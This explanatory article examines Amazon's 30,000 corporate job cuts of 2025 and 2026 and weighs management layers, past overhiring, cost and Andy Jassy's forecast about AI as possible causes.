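# Amazon's 16,000 corporate job cuts of January 2026 and the role of AI

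## Amazon's corporate workforce and its earlier job cuts

On 28 January 2026, Amazon told employees that it would cut about 16,000 corporate jobs. It had announced about 14,000 such cuts three months earlier, and the combined 30,000 were the largest workforce reduction in its history, Soper and Bishop (2026) reported in GeekWire in *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts*. Amazon (2026) told staff that the purpose was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Layers are the levels of management between the chief executive and the people who do the work. Amazon uses "ownership" to mean that one person or team has both the authority to make a decision and the responsibility for its result.

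The message announcing the cuts did not mention AI. Many people still suspected that AI was a reason, partly because chief executive Andy Jassy had forecast in June 2025 that it would shrink the corporate workforce. But Amazon had cut office jobs on nearly this scale once before, and Jassy had been complaining about layers of management since 2024.

### Office staff and warehouse staff

Amazon employed about 1,576,000 people at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K*. Most of them pack, sort and deliver goods. Roughly 350,000 are corporate employees, who work in offices, including about 50,000 in the Seattle region. The 30,000 cuts were to corporate jobs, so they amount to less than 2% of Amazon's total workforce but close to 9% of its office staff.

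An Amazon spokesperson gave the figure of 350,000 corporate employees in November 2022, as Fortune (2023) reported, so it predates the 27,000 job cuts that the company completed in 2023. Soper and Bishop found no public figure from Amazon later than early 2023. HR Dive, a trade publication for human resources staff, still used 350,000 in January 2026 to calculate that the cuts came to "close to 10%" of the corporate workforce. The figure would still be accurate if Amazon hired about as many office workers after 2023 as it had let go, which is quite possible, but no published count confirms it. The error is probably small. With 323,000 corporate employees instead of 350,000, the more recent cuts would come to 9.3% instead of 8.6%.

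A more detailed breakdown is available only for the United States, where federal rules require large employers to report their staff by job category. Amazon's *EEO-1 report* for October 2024 lists 1,192,263 US employees. Of these, 721,635 (about 60%) were "laborers and helpers", 159,678 were professionals, 83,506 were first-level and mid-level managers, and 4,152 were executives. The sum of the last three groups is not a reliable count of corporate employees, because the managers include people who run warehouses and Amazon warns that the categories differ from its own.

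Both parts of the company grew very fast during the pandemic. Total headcount doubled in two years, from 798,000 at the end of 2019 to 1,298,000 at the end of 2020 and 1,608,000 at the end of 2021, according to figures compiled by WisePPC, which sells advertising software to Amazon merchants. Most of the workers added in 2020 were in warehouses and delivery. Total headcount fell to 1,541,000 by the end of 2022.

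Amazon's corporate headcount is harder to track, but two figures are on record. In September 2021 Amazon had about 275,000 corporate and technology staff and planned to hire 55,000 more, according to a Reuters interview with Jassy reprinted in FM Magazine as *Amazon CEO unveils 55,000 tech jobs in first hiring push* (2021). Fourteen months later it had 350,000, some 20,000 more than planned. Jassy did not apologise for the expansion. Amazon was at one point adding as many as 1,400 people a day, according to *Amazon plans to lay off more than 10,000 workers* (Bove, 2022), and Jassy told a conference that winter, "We knew we might be overbuilding."

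The Seattle Times found from Amazon's federal filings that the company's corporate and technology workforce had already more than tripled between 2014 and 2018, before Covid.

A good part of Amazon's office staff work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. AWS rents out computing power, storage, databases and AI services on demand to customers including start-ups, government agencies and universities. Jassy led it from 2006 until he became Amazon's chief executive in July 2021. AWS brings in a modest share of Amazon's sales but most of its profit. McGraw Hill's *Amazon Layoffs*, a teaching article on the cuts, reports that in the third quarter of 2025 AWS accounted for $33 billion of Amazon's $180 billion in revenue and $11.4 billion of its $17.4 billion in operating income. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales had risen 37%, to a yearly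 rate of $169 billion. AWS staff are mostly corporate employees, so a cut to office jobs can affect many people in Amazon's most profitable business, which is also the one that builds data centres for AI.

### The 27,000 job cuts of 2022 and 2023

On 2 November 2022, Beth Galetti, who runs human resources at Amazon, told staff that the company would pause new corporate hiring for a few months. She cited an uncertain economy and the number of people Amazon had hired in the preceding years (Galetti, 2022). Two weeks later, Jassy announced the first job cuts, in the Devices and Books businesses, and voluntary departure offers in human resources. He warned that more cuts would follow in the new year.

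In January 2023, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy put the total number of job cuts at just over 18,000, most of them in the retail business and human resources. He said he was announcing the number sooner than he wanted to because an employee had leaked it. In March, Amazon announced another 9,000 cuts, mainly in AWS, human resources, advertising and the video-streaming service Twitch.

Jassy gave the fullest account of the reasoning in his March message, which Amazon published. He wrote that most of the company's businesses had added a great many people over several years, which had made sense at the time, but that "given the uncertain economy in which we reside", the company had now chosen to be "more streamlined in our costs and headcount". He said the cuts had come in stages because some teams had not finished their reviews in the autumn and he preferred to announce decisions as teams made them.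 Galetti gave much the same explanation in January 2026 for why the 16,000 cuts came after the earlier 14,000 rather than with them.

Jassy did not mention AI or management layers in any of these messages. He openly gave cost as the reason, and Amazon cut nearly 8% of its corporate workforce within about half a year. Its cuts in 2025 and 2026 totaled almost the same share, so their size alone is weak evidence that a new technology was responsible. However, Amazon's revenue and profits were rising when it made the later cuts, and it no longer cited a bad economy.

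### How a large US layoff proceeds

A layoff this large takes months, and US law sets part of the timetable. The *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (WARN) requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff. The act defines a mass layoff as one that, within 30 days, ends the jobs of at least 500 people at a single site, or of at least 50 if they make up a third of the staff there. The employer must notify each affected worker (or the workers' union), the state and the local government. Managers and salaried professionals have the same right to notice as hourly workers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*.

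Some states have stricter rules. Washington, where Amazon has its main headquarters, has had its own WARN law since 27 July 2025. It requires notice when an employer cuts at least 50 jobs in 30 days, whatever share of the workforce they represent, according to the law firm Miller Nash. States publish the WARN notices they receive, so outsiders can see where a company has cut jobs. The notices never add up to the announced total because they leave out jobs abroad and sites below the threshold.

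Employees who receive a layoff notice stay on the payroll until their separation date, when the job formally ends. In January 2026 Amazon offered most affected US staff 90 days to look for another position inside the company, a month longer than the federal minimum. Counted from 28 January, 90 days run to 28 April, so a person whom Amazon "cut" in January could still be an employee in the spring. Those who have not found a position by then, or have chosen not to look, receive severance pay, which WARN does not require, along with help finding work elsewhere and, where it applies, health insurance.

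An employer that skips the notice owes each worker back pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60. The Department of Labor does not enforce this, so the workers have to sue.

### The September 2024 memo and the ratio of managers

By the autumn of 2024, Jassy's complaint had shifted from cost to structure. In a memo to all employees that September, he wrote that in growing so quickly Amazon had "understandably added a lot of managers", and more layers with them. He said this had led to "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings", more managers who felt they had to review each proposal, and project leaders who held back from making recommendations because they expected someone else to decide. He argued that most decisions at Amazon don't need this much checking because they are "two-way doors", the company's term for choices a team can reverse if they turn out badly.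 He traced the problem to hiring over "the last 6-8 years", a period that again began well before the pandemic.

He told each organisation under a member of the senior leadership team to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He also opened a "Bureaucracy Mailbox" where anyone could report a pointless process, and ordered staff back to the office five days a week from 2 January 2025. For the previous 15 months, the rule had been at least three days. The office order attracted most of the attention, much of it hostile. Employees who spoke to Fortune (2024) that day thought it went against Amazon's professed aim of being a good employer. He mentioned generative AI once in the memo, in a list of newer businesses that he said were progressing well.

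A target of raising the ratio of individual contributors to managers by 15% does not necessarily require dismissing managers. In a department of 100 individual contributors and 25 managers, the ratio is 4 to 1, and a 15% rise would bring it to 4.6 to 1.

| What the department does | Contributors | Managers | Ratio | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 25 | 4.00 | 125 |
| Dismisses 4 managers | 100 | 21 | 4.76 | 121 |
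| Turns 3 managers into contributors | 103 | 22 | 4.68 | 125 |
| Hires 15 contributors | 115 | 25 | 4.60 | 140 |

Dismissing three managers would fall just short, at 4.55. Moving three managers into contributor jobs is enough, because each move removes a manager and adds a contributor. None of these routes involves AI, and only the first involves dismissing anyone. If the department instead dismissed 16 contributors and kept all its managers, the ratio would drop to 3.36, further from the target. A layoff that falls mainly on engineers and other people who manage no one therefore cannot meet this target, and the employer needs some other reason for it.

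Analysts at Morgan Stanley expected dismissals, estimating that Amazon had 105,770 managers and could let go of up to 13,834 of them (Shibu, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the 'Way to Get Ahead' at Amazon*). Amazon would have to cut almost exactly that many, about 13% of its managers, to reach the target by removing managers alone and keeping the number of individual contributors fixed.

In March 2025 Amazon said that it had reached the goal, and that there were "a number of ways" to do so "without eliminating roles". Shibu wrote that the company had combined teams and moved some managers down a level, and that the only layoffs in the period were a few dozen in communications and sustainability. Jassy continued to push for smaller teams. "There's no award for having a big team," he told a company meeting that month, in a recording that reached the press.

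This history only partly supports Amazon's explanation in January 2026 that it was cutting 16,000 jobs to reduce layers. Jassy had complained in writing about layers nine months before his forecast about AI, so he can hardly have invented the complaint later as a cover for replacing people with software. However, Amazon had met its only published target for reducing management ten months before the January announcement, and had done so without mass layoffs. Amazon may well have sincerely wanted fewer layers, but that does not by itself account for 30,000 departures.

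Some still gave the older explanation, that Amazon had hired too many people too quickly. Scott Bickley, an adviser at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told HR Dive's sister publication that outsiders did not appreciate how "big and bloated" Amazon had become after Covid, and he saw the January cuts as "trimming and right-sizing". The figures are consistent with this view. Amazon added about 75,000 corporate employees between September 2021 and November 2022 alone, more than the 57,000 it cut in all the large rounds under Jassy. Overhiring explains the timing less well, because by the autumn of 2025 the surge was three years old and Amazon had already cut 27,000 jobs on account of it.

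## Andy Jassy's June 2025 forecast that AI would shrink the corporate workforce

On 17 June 2025, Jassy emailed Amazon's employees about generative AI, and Amazon published the email on its website the same day. Most of the email describes products, but near the end Jassy wrote that the company expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the next few years.

### What Jassy wrote

Jassy began with the AI tools Amazon offered its customers. Alexa+, a new version of the company's voice assistant, could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Tens of millions of people were using an AI shopping assistant. Shoppers could also photograph an item to find it on Amazon, have an AI agent buy something from another merchant's website, or have their clothing size predicted. Nearly half a million independent sellers were using AI to create product listings or get advice, and more than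 50,000 advertisers had used Amazon's AI tools in the first quarter. He also listed chips, AI models and coding assistants for AWS customers.

His list of uses inside Amazon was much shorter. Amazon was using AI in its warehouse network to help decide where to put stock, forecast demand and make robots more efficient. It had also rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and was using the technology to assemble product pages. Jassy counted "over 1,000 Generative AI services and applications in progress or built" and called that a small fraction of what Amazon would eventually have. He did not separate finished software from unfinished, or customer products from internal tools, so it is hard to tell from the figure how much office work AI was already doing.

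He gave three reasons for going faster. First, he said AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks for people, would change how everyone works. He expected billions of them, doing research, writing code, translating and spotting anomalies, though he conceded that "many of these agents have yet to be built". Second, he said agents would take over rote work and let Amazon invent more things more quickly. Third, he wanted to run Amazon like "the world's largest start-up", with lean teams. He promised that senior leaders would keep taking steps to help staff "move faster, have more ownership, and invent more easily", and called AI "a substantial catalyst" for this.

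Amazon also used the word "ownership" in January 2026 to explain the 16,000 cuts. The official explanation and the AI explanation are harder to separate than they look, because Jassy had already described AI as a way to create the kind of company that Amazon later said the cuts were for. He did not write that AI would replace managers or remove layers.

After promising to build AI agents in every business unit and in administrative departments, Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs "and more people doing other types of jobs". He said it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time", but he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the company's office staff over the next few years. He advised employees to take AI training, to experiment, and to work out "how to get more done with scrappier teams".

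### What the forecast committed Amazon to

Jassy expected AI to eliminate more corporate jobs at Amazon than it created in the near term, which is a stronger claim than saying that it would eliminate some jobs. He was unsure about the distant future.

Jassy didn't say how many jobs would go, so a fall of either 1,000 or 100,000 would fit his forecast. He gave no date more specific than "the next few years" and didn't name the jobs that Amazon would need fewer people to do.

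Outsiders would also struggle to check the forecast without an up-to-date count of corporate staff. A year later, Fore (2026), in *'Wipe out and change are different'*, still put the number at 350,000 for the end of 2025, although Amazon had announced the first 14,000 cuts by then. Amazon may have hired replacements, but more likely journalists were still using the old number.

Jassy also did not write that the fall would come through layoffs. A company can shrink by leaving posts empty when people quit or retire. If 5% of Amazon's 350,000 office employees left in a year and the company replaced only half of them, the corporate workforce would fall by 8,750 without any layoffs. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, read the memo this way. He told Sriram and Varghese of Reuters, in *Amazon's corporate workforce may shrink as AI takes over routine tasks*, that AI was raising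 productivity so fast that "the need for hiring will diminish over time", and that the slowdown was sharpest in software development. On that reading, the forecast could have come true without the layoffs that began four months later.

### How AI use could lead to fewer jobs

For AI to reduce headcount, several things have to happen in turn. Software takes over some tasks, and each employee then gets more done. The work the company wants done grows by less than this gain in output. Managers then close the posts they no longer need, or leave them unfilled. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the company may still benefit from AI, but its workforce does not shrink because of it.

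If a team of 100 people spends half its time on routine work and AI cuts the time for that work by 20%, the routine work needs the equivalent of 40 people instead of 50. The other half still needs 50, so 90 people can do what 100 did before. In general, if a share *r* of the work is routine and total work grows by a fraction *g*, the team needs 100 × (1 + *g*) × (1 − 0.2*r*) people.

| Growth in the team's work | Staff needed without AI | With AI, half the work routine | With AI, all the work routine |
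|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 10% | 110 | 99 | 88 |
| 20% | 120 | 108 | 96 |
| 30% | 130 | 117 | 104 |

If demand is flat, the team that does half routine work can lose ten people. If its work grows by more than about 11%, it needs more people than it started with, even if AI works exactly as hoped. At 20% growth, it hires eight people instead of 20. The team is then smaller than it would have been without AI but larger than when it started, whereas Jassy forecast that Amazon's corporate workforce would shrink.

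The result also depends on how much time employees spend checking the software's output. If checking takes up half the time saved, the team needs 95 people under flat demand instead of 90. If it takes up none, the same calculation for all 350,000 corporate employees makes 35,000 posts unnecessary, somewhat more than Amazon went on to cut. A modest time saving could therefore in principle account for cuts of that size, provided that Amazon had no additional work for its office staff.

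### The evidence for each step

Jassy gave many examples to support his claim that AI was taking over tasks, but few of them concerned office work. A New York Times report from the month before, reposted on a university blog as *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* (2025), contained better evidence. Amazon engineers described tools that could generate large portions of a program, and one called them "scarily good". Engineers were also using AI to test software and draft one-page proposals. Six weeks after the memo, Jassy added finance to his examples, telling investors that AI was changing how Amazon did coding, finance and customer service (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*). Agents for sales work followed in March 2026.

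The memo contains little about output per person. Jassy wrote that AI had improved delivery speed and the cost of serving customers, which concerns warehouses, and he gave no figure for office staff. He had given one in 2024, when he wrote that AI had saved "the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years", or a year's work for 4,500 developers, in upgrading old software. Companies often put off such upgrades, however, and if Amazon would otherwise have left much of this work undone, the saving did not reduce the number of developers it needed. Engineers' accounts varied. One said that website features that once took a few weeks now often had to be ready within days, partly because of AI and partly because the team held fewer meetings. Another reported more modest gains.

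Jassy gave no evidence that efficiency would grow faster than the demand for work, nor did he explain why it would, and his own reasons for going faster suggest the opposite. He wanted agents so that Amazon could invent more for its customers, and a company that invents more usually has more to build and maintain. This assumption is the weakest point in the forecast, since the table shows how much depends on it.

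The experience of Amazon's programmers over the following year gives some reason to doubt the forecast. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said in June 2026 that most Amazon engineers no longer wrote code line by line, in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. They should therefore have been the office workers whose numbers AI was most likely to shrink, yet Amazon had more software developers than two years earlier, Fore reported. Garman's account of their work helps explain why. Developers put the time they saved into deciding what to build and into "babysitting deployments", or watching over new software as it goes live, because the systems for releasing code had not caught up with the speed of writing it. Garman has a motive to be optimistic, since he sells AI agents to companies that worry about what these will do to their staff. Amazon's total corporate workforce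 could also shrink while the number of developers grows, if other departments lose more people.

IBM is a similar case. Its chief executive said that AI agents had replaced hundreds of human resources workers while the company's total employment rose, according to *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Jassy's remark about "scrappier teams" shows that he intended to cut jobs, but he gave no example of a team that had shrunk. An anonymous engineer in the New York Times report said that his team was about half the size it had been a year earlier and that managers expected roughly the same amount of code from it, with AI making up the difference. This is only one account, and he did not say whether AI had allowed the team to shrink or whether the team had shrunk first and then had to cope. Amazon replied that it regularly reviewed whether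 teams had enough staff and might enlarge them.

By June 2025, Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had gone further than Amazon. It required employees who asked for a new hire to explain why AI couldn't do the job, according to Day and Soper (2025) in *Amazon's Jassy says AI will reduce company's corporate ranks*. That rule tied the number of posts directly to AI, and Jassy announced no such rule. Amazon's corporate hiring still had not recovered from the cuts of 2022 and 2023, even though revenue and capital expenditure were rising, according to Quartz's *AI means Amazon will need fewer white-collar workers over time, CEO says*. But a company that believes it hired too many people would hold back on hiring with or without AI.

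Managers may instead use the gain to demand more from the same people, in which case AI would change the job without changing the headcount. The Amazon engineers said the company had raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, called this "a speedup for knowledge workers".

### How employees reacted

Employees discussed the memo on Slack. Quartz's *Amazon faces worker backlash over CEO's AI remarks* relayed some of the messages, which Business Insider had seen. Most were hostile. One person wrote that there was "nothing more motivating on a Tuesday" than reading that AI would take your job. Another called the company's direction "dangerous". A third gave Jassy some credit for having at least "said the quiet part out loud".

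Employees' more substantial complaint was that Amazon would use AI to cut staff when it could have let existing teams accomplish more. One wrote that this was the opposite of "Think Big", one of Amazon's official leadership principles, and that Jassy's vision amounted to "do what we do today cheaper, and also AI will happen". Whether time savings lead to fewer employees or more products is partly a decision for management, and Jassy had announced the outcome in his memo without defending the choice.

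The little approval that employees expressed was for replacing middle managers. A few thought that AI could do this and that "no one would notice", which is close to what Jassy had been complaining about since 2024. Others asked whether the cuts would also reach senior vice presidents: "Will it result in less SVPs?" Journalists chose which messages to quote, so the quotes show which arguments were circulating but not how many of Amazon's office workers held each view.

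### The memo as a message to investors

Amazon chose to publish Jassy's email rather than keep it internal, and would not explain why. A spokesperson referred CBS News back to the email, according to the outlet's article *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*.

Four weeks before the memo, at the annual shareholder meeting, Jassy had defended Amazon's heavy spending on AI and promised investors that they would end up "very happy" (Del Rey, 2025, *Andy Jassy makes the case for Amazon's extraordinary AI spending*). A public forecast of lower staff costs would help to make that case. On the day of the memo, Del Rey (2025), in *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO*, asked whether it was "a wink-wink to Wall Street" and answered, "I suppose." He thought it more likely that Jassy wanted to push parts of the company that were resisting AI. He thought it possible,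 but less likely, that the memo was meant as cover for layoffs that had little to do with AI.

Amazon's shares were down 0.4% on the afternoon of Jassy's forecast, according to CBS News, a move too small to indicate much about how investors viewed it.

Jassy's later remarks were softer or narrower. Two weeks after the memo, he told CNBC that there would be fewer people in jobs that AI "actually starts to automate" but new jobs in areas such as robotics (Edwards, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says AI will probably mean fewer jobs*). On the July call with investors, he said that AI would make "all our teammates' jobs more enjoyable". When the first 14,000 cuts came in October 2025, he attributed them to culture. He was blunter again in early 2026, telling CNBC that for many long-standing jobs "you won't need as many human beings", as NDTV reported. But this too was a claim about particular kinds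 of work, and other jobs could still make up the loss.

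## The first 14,000 job cuts, October 2025

Four months after Jassy's forecast, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. The press learned of the plan two weeks before most employees did, and Amazon then gave three explanations for the cuts in three days.

### Press reports before the announcement

On 14 October 2025, *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* (Del Rey, 2025) reported that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff. The division, which Amazon calls People eXperience and Technology (PXT), had more than 10,000 employees worldwide, many of them recruiters, so 15% would have been 1,500 jobs or a little more. Del Rey's sources also expected layoffs in the consumer business, but he could not learn how many people would be laid off or when. Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel declined to comment.

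Amazon regularly gives managers a target for "unregretted attrition", the percentage of employees it would be content to lose through resignations, pressure to leave or layoffs. According to Del Rey, people inside the company were discussing the new cuts differently from these routine departures, an early hint that the cuts would be larger. Meanwhile, Amazon was adding warehouse staff, and on the same day it announced that it would hire 250,000 seasonal workers.

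On Monday 27 October, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Amazon would cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, nearly 10% of its office staff, beginning the next day. A long version of the report, published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate job cuts, sources say*, listed human resources, operations, devices and services, and AWS among the divisions that might lose people. Amazon had asked managers of the affected teams to train that Monday in how to talk to their staff after the notification emails went out.

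Other outlets repeated the figure of 30,000, but it came from Reuters' three sources. Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025) credited Reuters for the total and used separate sources for the list of departments, which included logistics, payments and video games.

Reuters' sources said Amazon wanted to reduce expenses and compensate for overhiring during the pandemic. Two of them said the layoff was so large partly because too few employees had quit after Amazon ordered them to work in the office five days a week. Amazon was telling some employees who did not come in every day, in some cases because they lived far from an office, that they had resigned voluntarily and would get no severance pay.

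Reuters did not attribute any remark about AI to these sources. It cited Jassy's June forecast and quoted an outside analyst, Sky Canaves of the research firm eMarketer, who thought the cuts showed that Amazon was "likely realizing enough AI-driven productivity gains" to manage with far fewer people. She inferred this from the size of the layoff. She also said that Amazon was under pressure to offset its spending on AI infrastructure, a different explanation that doesn't depend on AI doing anyone's job.

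### Galetti's memo of 28 October

Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, announced the cuts to employees on 28 October in a memo that Amazon (2025) published the same day. She wrote that there would be "an overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles". This was about 4% of the office staff and less than half the number Reuters had reported.

Galetti wrote that Amazon would cut in some areas and hire in others, for an "overall" reduction of 14,000 jobs. Taken literally, this is a net figure, so more than 14,000 people could have lost their jobs. In January 2026 she described the second round as reductions affecting about 16,000 roles and did not mention subtracting new hires. The usual total of 30,000 may therefore add a net figure to a gross one. Amazon has not published the numbers needed to confirm this, and the press treated both figures as counts of people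 laid off.

Galetti explained the purpose of the cuts before giving their number. She recalled Jassy's 2024 memo on layers and bureaucracy, thanked employees for acting on it, and called the new cuts "a continuation of this work". The aim was to keep "further reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards Amazon's "biggest bets" and what mattered most to customers. Her description overstates the continuity, since Amazon had met Jassy's target for the ratio of managers seven months earlier without mass layoffs.

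Galetti did not name the biggest bets. AI was surely one of them. Two days later, the chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, told investors that Amazon would keep investing heavily, "especially in AI". If Galetti did mean AI, it was partly a reason for the cuts because spending on it competed with salaries for the company's money.

She mentioned AI by name only once, after explaining the cuts and the support for people who lost their jobs. She wrote that some employees might ask why Amazon was cutting jobs when it was performing well. She answered that AI was "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and was enabling companies to innovate much faster, so Amazon needed a leaner structure, "with fewer layers and more ownership", in order to act fast.

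Galetti's argument differs from the one in Jassy's June email. Jassy expected AI to make Amazon's office work more efficient, so that the company would need fewer people to do it. Galetti argued that AI was speeding up business in general and that Amazon's layers would slow the company down. Her argument would also apply to a company whose own staff had never used AI. It is incomplete, because faster competition is a reason for fewer approvals and quicker decisions but could equally be a reason to employ more engineers.

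Many news reports did not make this distinction. NBC News' *Tens of thousands of layoffs are being blamed on AI* presented AI as a leading cause by Amazon's own account, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025) described the cuts as "driven in part" by the company's adoption of AI. Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) reported that Galetti saw them as a response to "automation and artificial intelligence" as well as bureaucracy, although she had not mentioned automation. GeekWire paraphrased her as writing that AI was enabling "teams" to innovate faster, where she had written "companies", which made the sentence seem to be about the productivity of Amazon's own employees. These readings are understandable so soon after the June forecast, but Galetti did not attribute any of the 14,000 cuts to work that AI had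 taken over.

### The sentence about 2026

Galetti came closer to the June forecast when she wrote about 2026. Amazon would keep hiring in important areas, she wrote, but would also look for more places to "remove layers, increase ownership, and realize efficiency gains". She added that Jassy had talked about this earlier in the year. In The Verge article *Amazon is cutting 14,000 corporate jobs*, Hart took this as a reference to the June email, and the wording supports him. Jassy had written that the workforce would shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company". AI is therefore more strongly linked to the cuts Galetti expected in 2026 than to the ones she was announcing.

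Hart noted that more layoffs might follow. GeekWire (2025) noted that the total could still reach the 30,000 Reuters had reported, and it did in January. Galetti then explained that some units had completed their changes in October while others had only just finished (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Most likely, the two rounds were one programme of cuts and Reuters' sources knew its approximate size before it began. They had warned that the number could change with Amazon's financial priorities, so the exact match between their figure and the total may be partly luck. Amazon also charged $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs to the quarter that ended on 30 September, which suggests that planning was well advanced by then. If the two rounds were one programme, the reasons Amazon gave in October are also evidence about the January cuts.

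### What Nantel and Jassy said next

Within hours of the memo, Amazon played down AI's role. "AI is not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions," Nantel said in a statement that Hart added to his article after publication. She repeated that the cuts continued the previous year's effort to reduce layers, but Hart noted that she gave no specifics. A representative who did not want to be named gave NBC News the same sentence and would not comment on how it fitted with the memo.

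Nantel's statement implies that AI was the reason for a small share of the cuts. If "the vast majority" means 80% to 90% of the 14,000 jobs, the remainder is 1,400 to 2,800. Amazon did not say which jobs these were or what software had made them unnecessary. Still, this was the closest it came in October to acknowledging that some of its office staff had lost their jobs because of AI.

Jassy spoke about the cuts two days later, on the quarterly call with investors. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat for the foreseeable future. According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Jassy replied that the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and gave culture as the reason.

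Jassy used "culture" to mean how Amazon makes decisions. As in his 2024 memo, he argued that fast growth had added layers, which can weaken the ownership of those "who are doing the actual work" and slow the company down. His complaint was about the structure the dismissed employees worked in. He did not say they had been a poor cultural fit, although Quiroz-Gutierrez interpreted him that way in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*.

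Jassy returned to technology at the end of his answer, saying he doubted there had ever been a more important time to be lean, flat and fast, given "the technology transformation happening right now". Galetti had made the same argument in the memo. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying 'A Lot Of Nvidia,' AI Chip Innovation* (2025) quoted the answer at length but left out the words about technology, so its readers saw only the denial. Jassy never answered Mahaney's question about future headcount.

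| | Galetti, 28 October | Nantel, 28 October | Jassy, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy, more resources for the "biggest bets" | Fewer layers, more ownership | "Culture", meaning fewer layers and more ownership |
| AI as the direct reason for cuts | Not claimed for any job | Not for "the vast majority" | "Not even really", at least for now |
| AI as a reason to move faster | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
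| Money | Resources to move to other areas | Not mentioned | "Not really financially driven" |
| Further cuts | Expected in 2026 | Not mentioned | Question not answered |

The three accounts of AI's role contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. All three can be true if Amazon removed most of the jobs to simplify its structure, believed that AI made this urgent, and had already automated a little of the work. Nantel conceded slightly more than Jassy did, but Jassy's "not really" leaves room for a few exceptions. His "not right now, at least" also left open the possibility that the June forecast would come true.

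The accounts disagree more sharply about money. Reuters' sources had named expenses as a motive, and moving resources to the biggest bets is a financial decision even for a healthy company. Jassy may have meant only that Amazon was not short of money, which was true, since operating income for the quarter would have been $21.7 billion without the severance charge and a legal settlement. But his answer didn't rule out that Amazon preferred to spend its money on something other than salaries.

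The credibility of Amazon's denials about AI depends partly on what the company stood to gain from them. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told NBC News that a company would be wise to credit AI for layoffs whether or not it was the cause, because the alternative is to admit to weak profits or overstaffing. Ernie Tedeschi, a former White House economist, said in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI, as cuts spark job* (2025) that companies were under heavy pressure to show investors and boards that they were adopting AI. Jassy instead told investors that AI was not really the cause, and that Amazon had accumulated too many layers while he and his predecessor were running it. His explanation is more believable because it did not flatter him. However, employees had reacted angrily to the June email, and Amazon had an obvious interest in avoiding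 more headlines about AI destroying jobs.

Amazon's layoff notice in New York is consistent with the denials but adds little to them, because no company that filed in the same period reported automation as a cause. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers filing WARN notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and a company that ticks the box must name the technology, according to The National Law Review (2026). None of the more than 160 companies that filed in roughly the first year, including Amazon, ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Goldman Sachs was also among them, although NBC News had reported that it was planning to reduce the number of jobs that AI could potentially do.

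### The teams and levels affected

Amazon did not publish a list of the affected units. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said the layoffs affected units ranging from logistics and payments to video games and cloud computing. Business Insider found more affected units in internal Slack messages, which mentioned advertising, recruitment, devices, the Fire TV streaming business and a group that analysed customer behaviour. Amazon notified employees in the United States, Canada and Europe. In Germany, it informed the works council, which represents employees, and some staff saw an alert that their work devices were in "reduced functionality mode". The alert usually appears when Amazon is closing or transferring someone's job.

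Bob Carrigan, who runs the audiobook company Audible, wrote to his staff that more organisational changes would follow, to add "focus and speed" in the areas where the business could grow most. Tapas Roy, the vice president in charge of software for Amazon's devices, emailed his staff to announce cuts in his operating systems and services team and asked those who remained to "lean in on AI". Of everything reported that day, Roy's email comes closest to linking AI to job cuts in a particular team. It shows that he expected AI to help a smaller team cope, but not that AI had made the employees who were cut unnecessary.

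A simpler explanation for the cuts to recruiting is that a company planning to hire fewer people needs fewer recruiters, whatever software they use. This fits Fortune's early report about human resources, and it holds whether Amazon was hiring less because of AI, because of past overhiring or to save money.

It is harder to establish how many managers lost their jobs, which matters because the official purpose was to remove layers of management. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the cuts "mostly affected middle managers". The best public check is the list of job titles that Amazon filed in Washington State. Just over 500 of the 2,303 people affected there (about 22%) had manager-level titles, and more than 600 were software engineers, according to GeekWire. The list also included senior and principal employees, ranks that at Amazon often belong to experienced specialists who manage nobody.

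Business Insider also saw an internal breakdown of about 7,500 early notices. A figure of 78% in it probably describes a range of job grades that includes both managers and experienced staff without a team. Some readers have taken it to be the share of managers, which is very unlikely under the definition of a manager used in the Washington count. That share would mean about 5,850 managers among the 7,500. If the breakdown included everyone on the Washington list, about 5,300 of those managers would have to be among only 5,200 people outside Washington.

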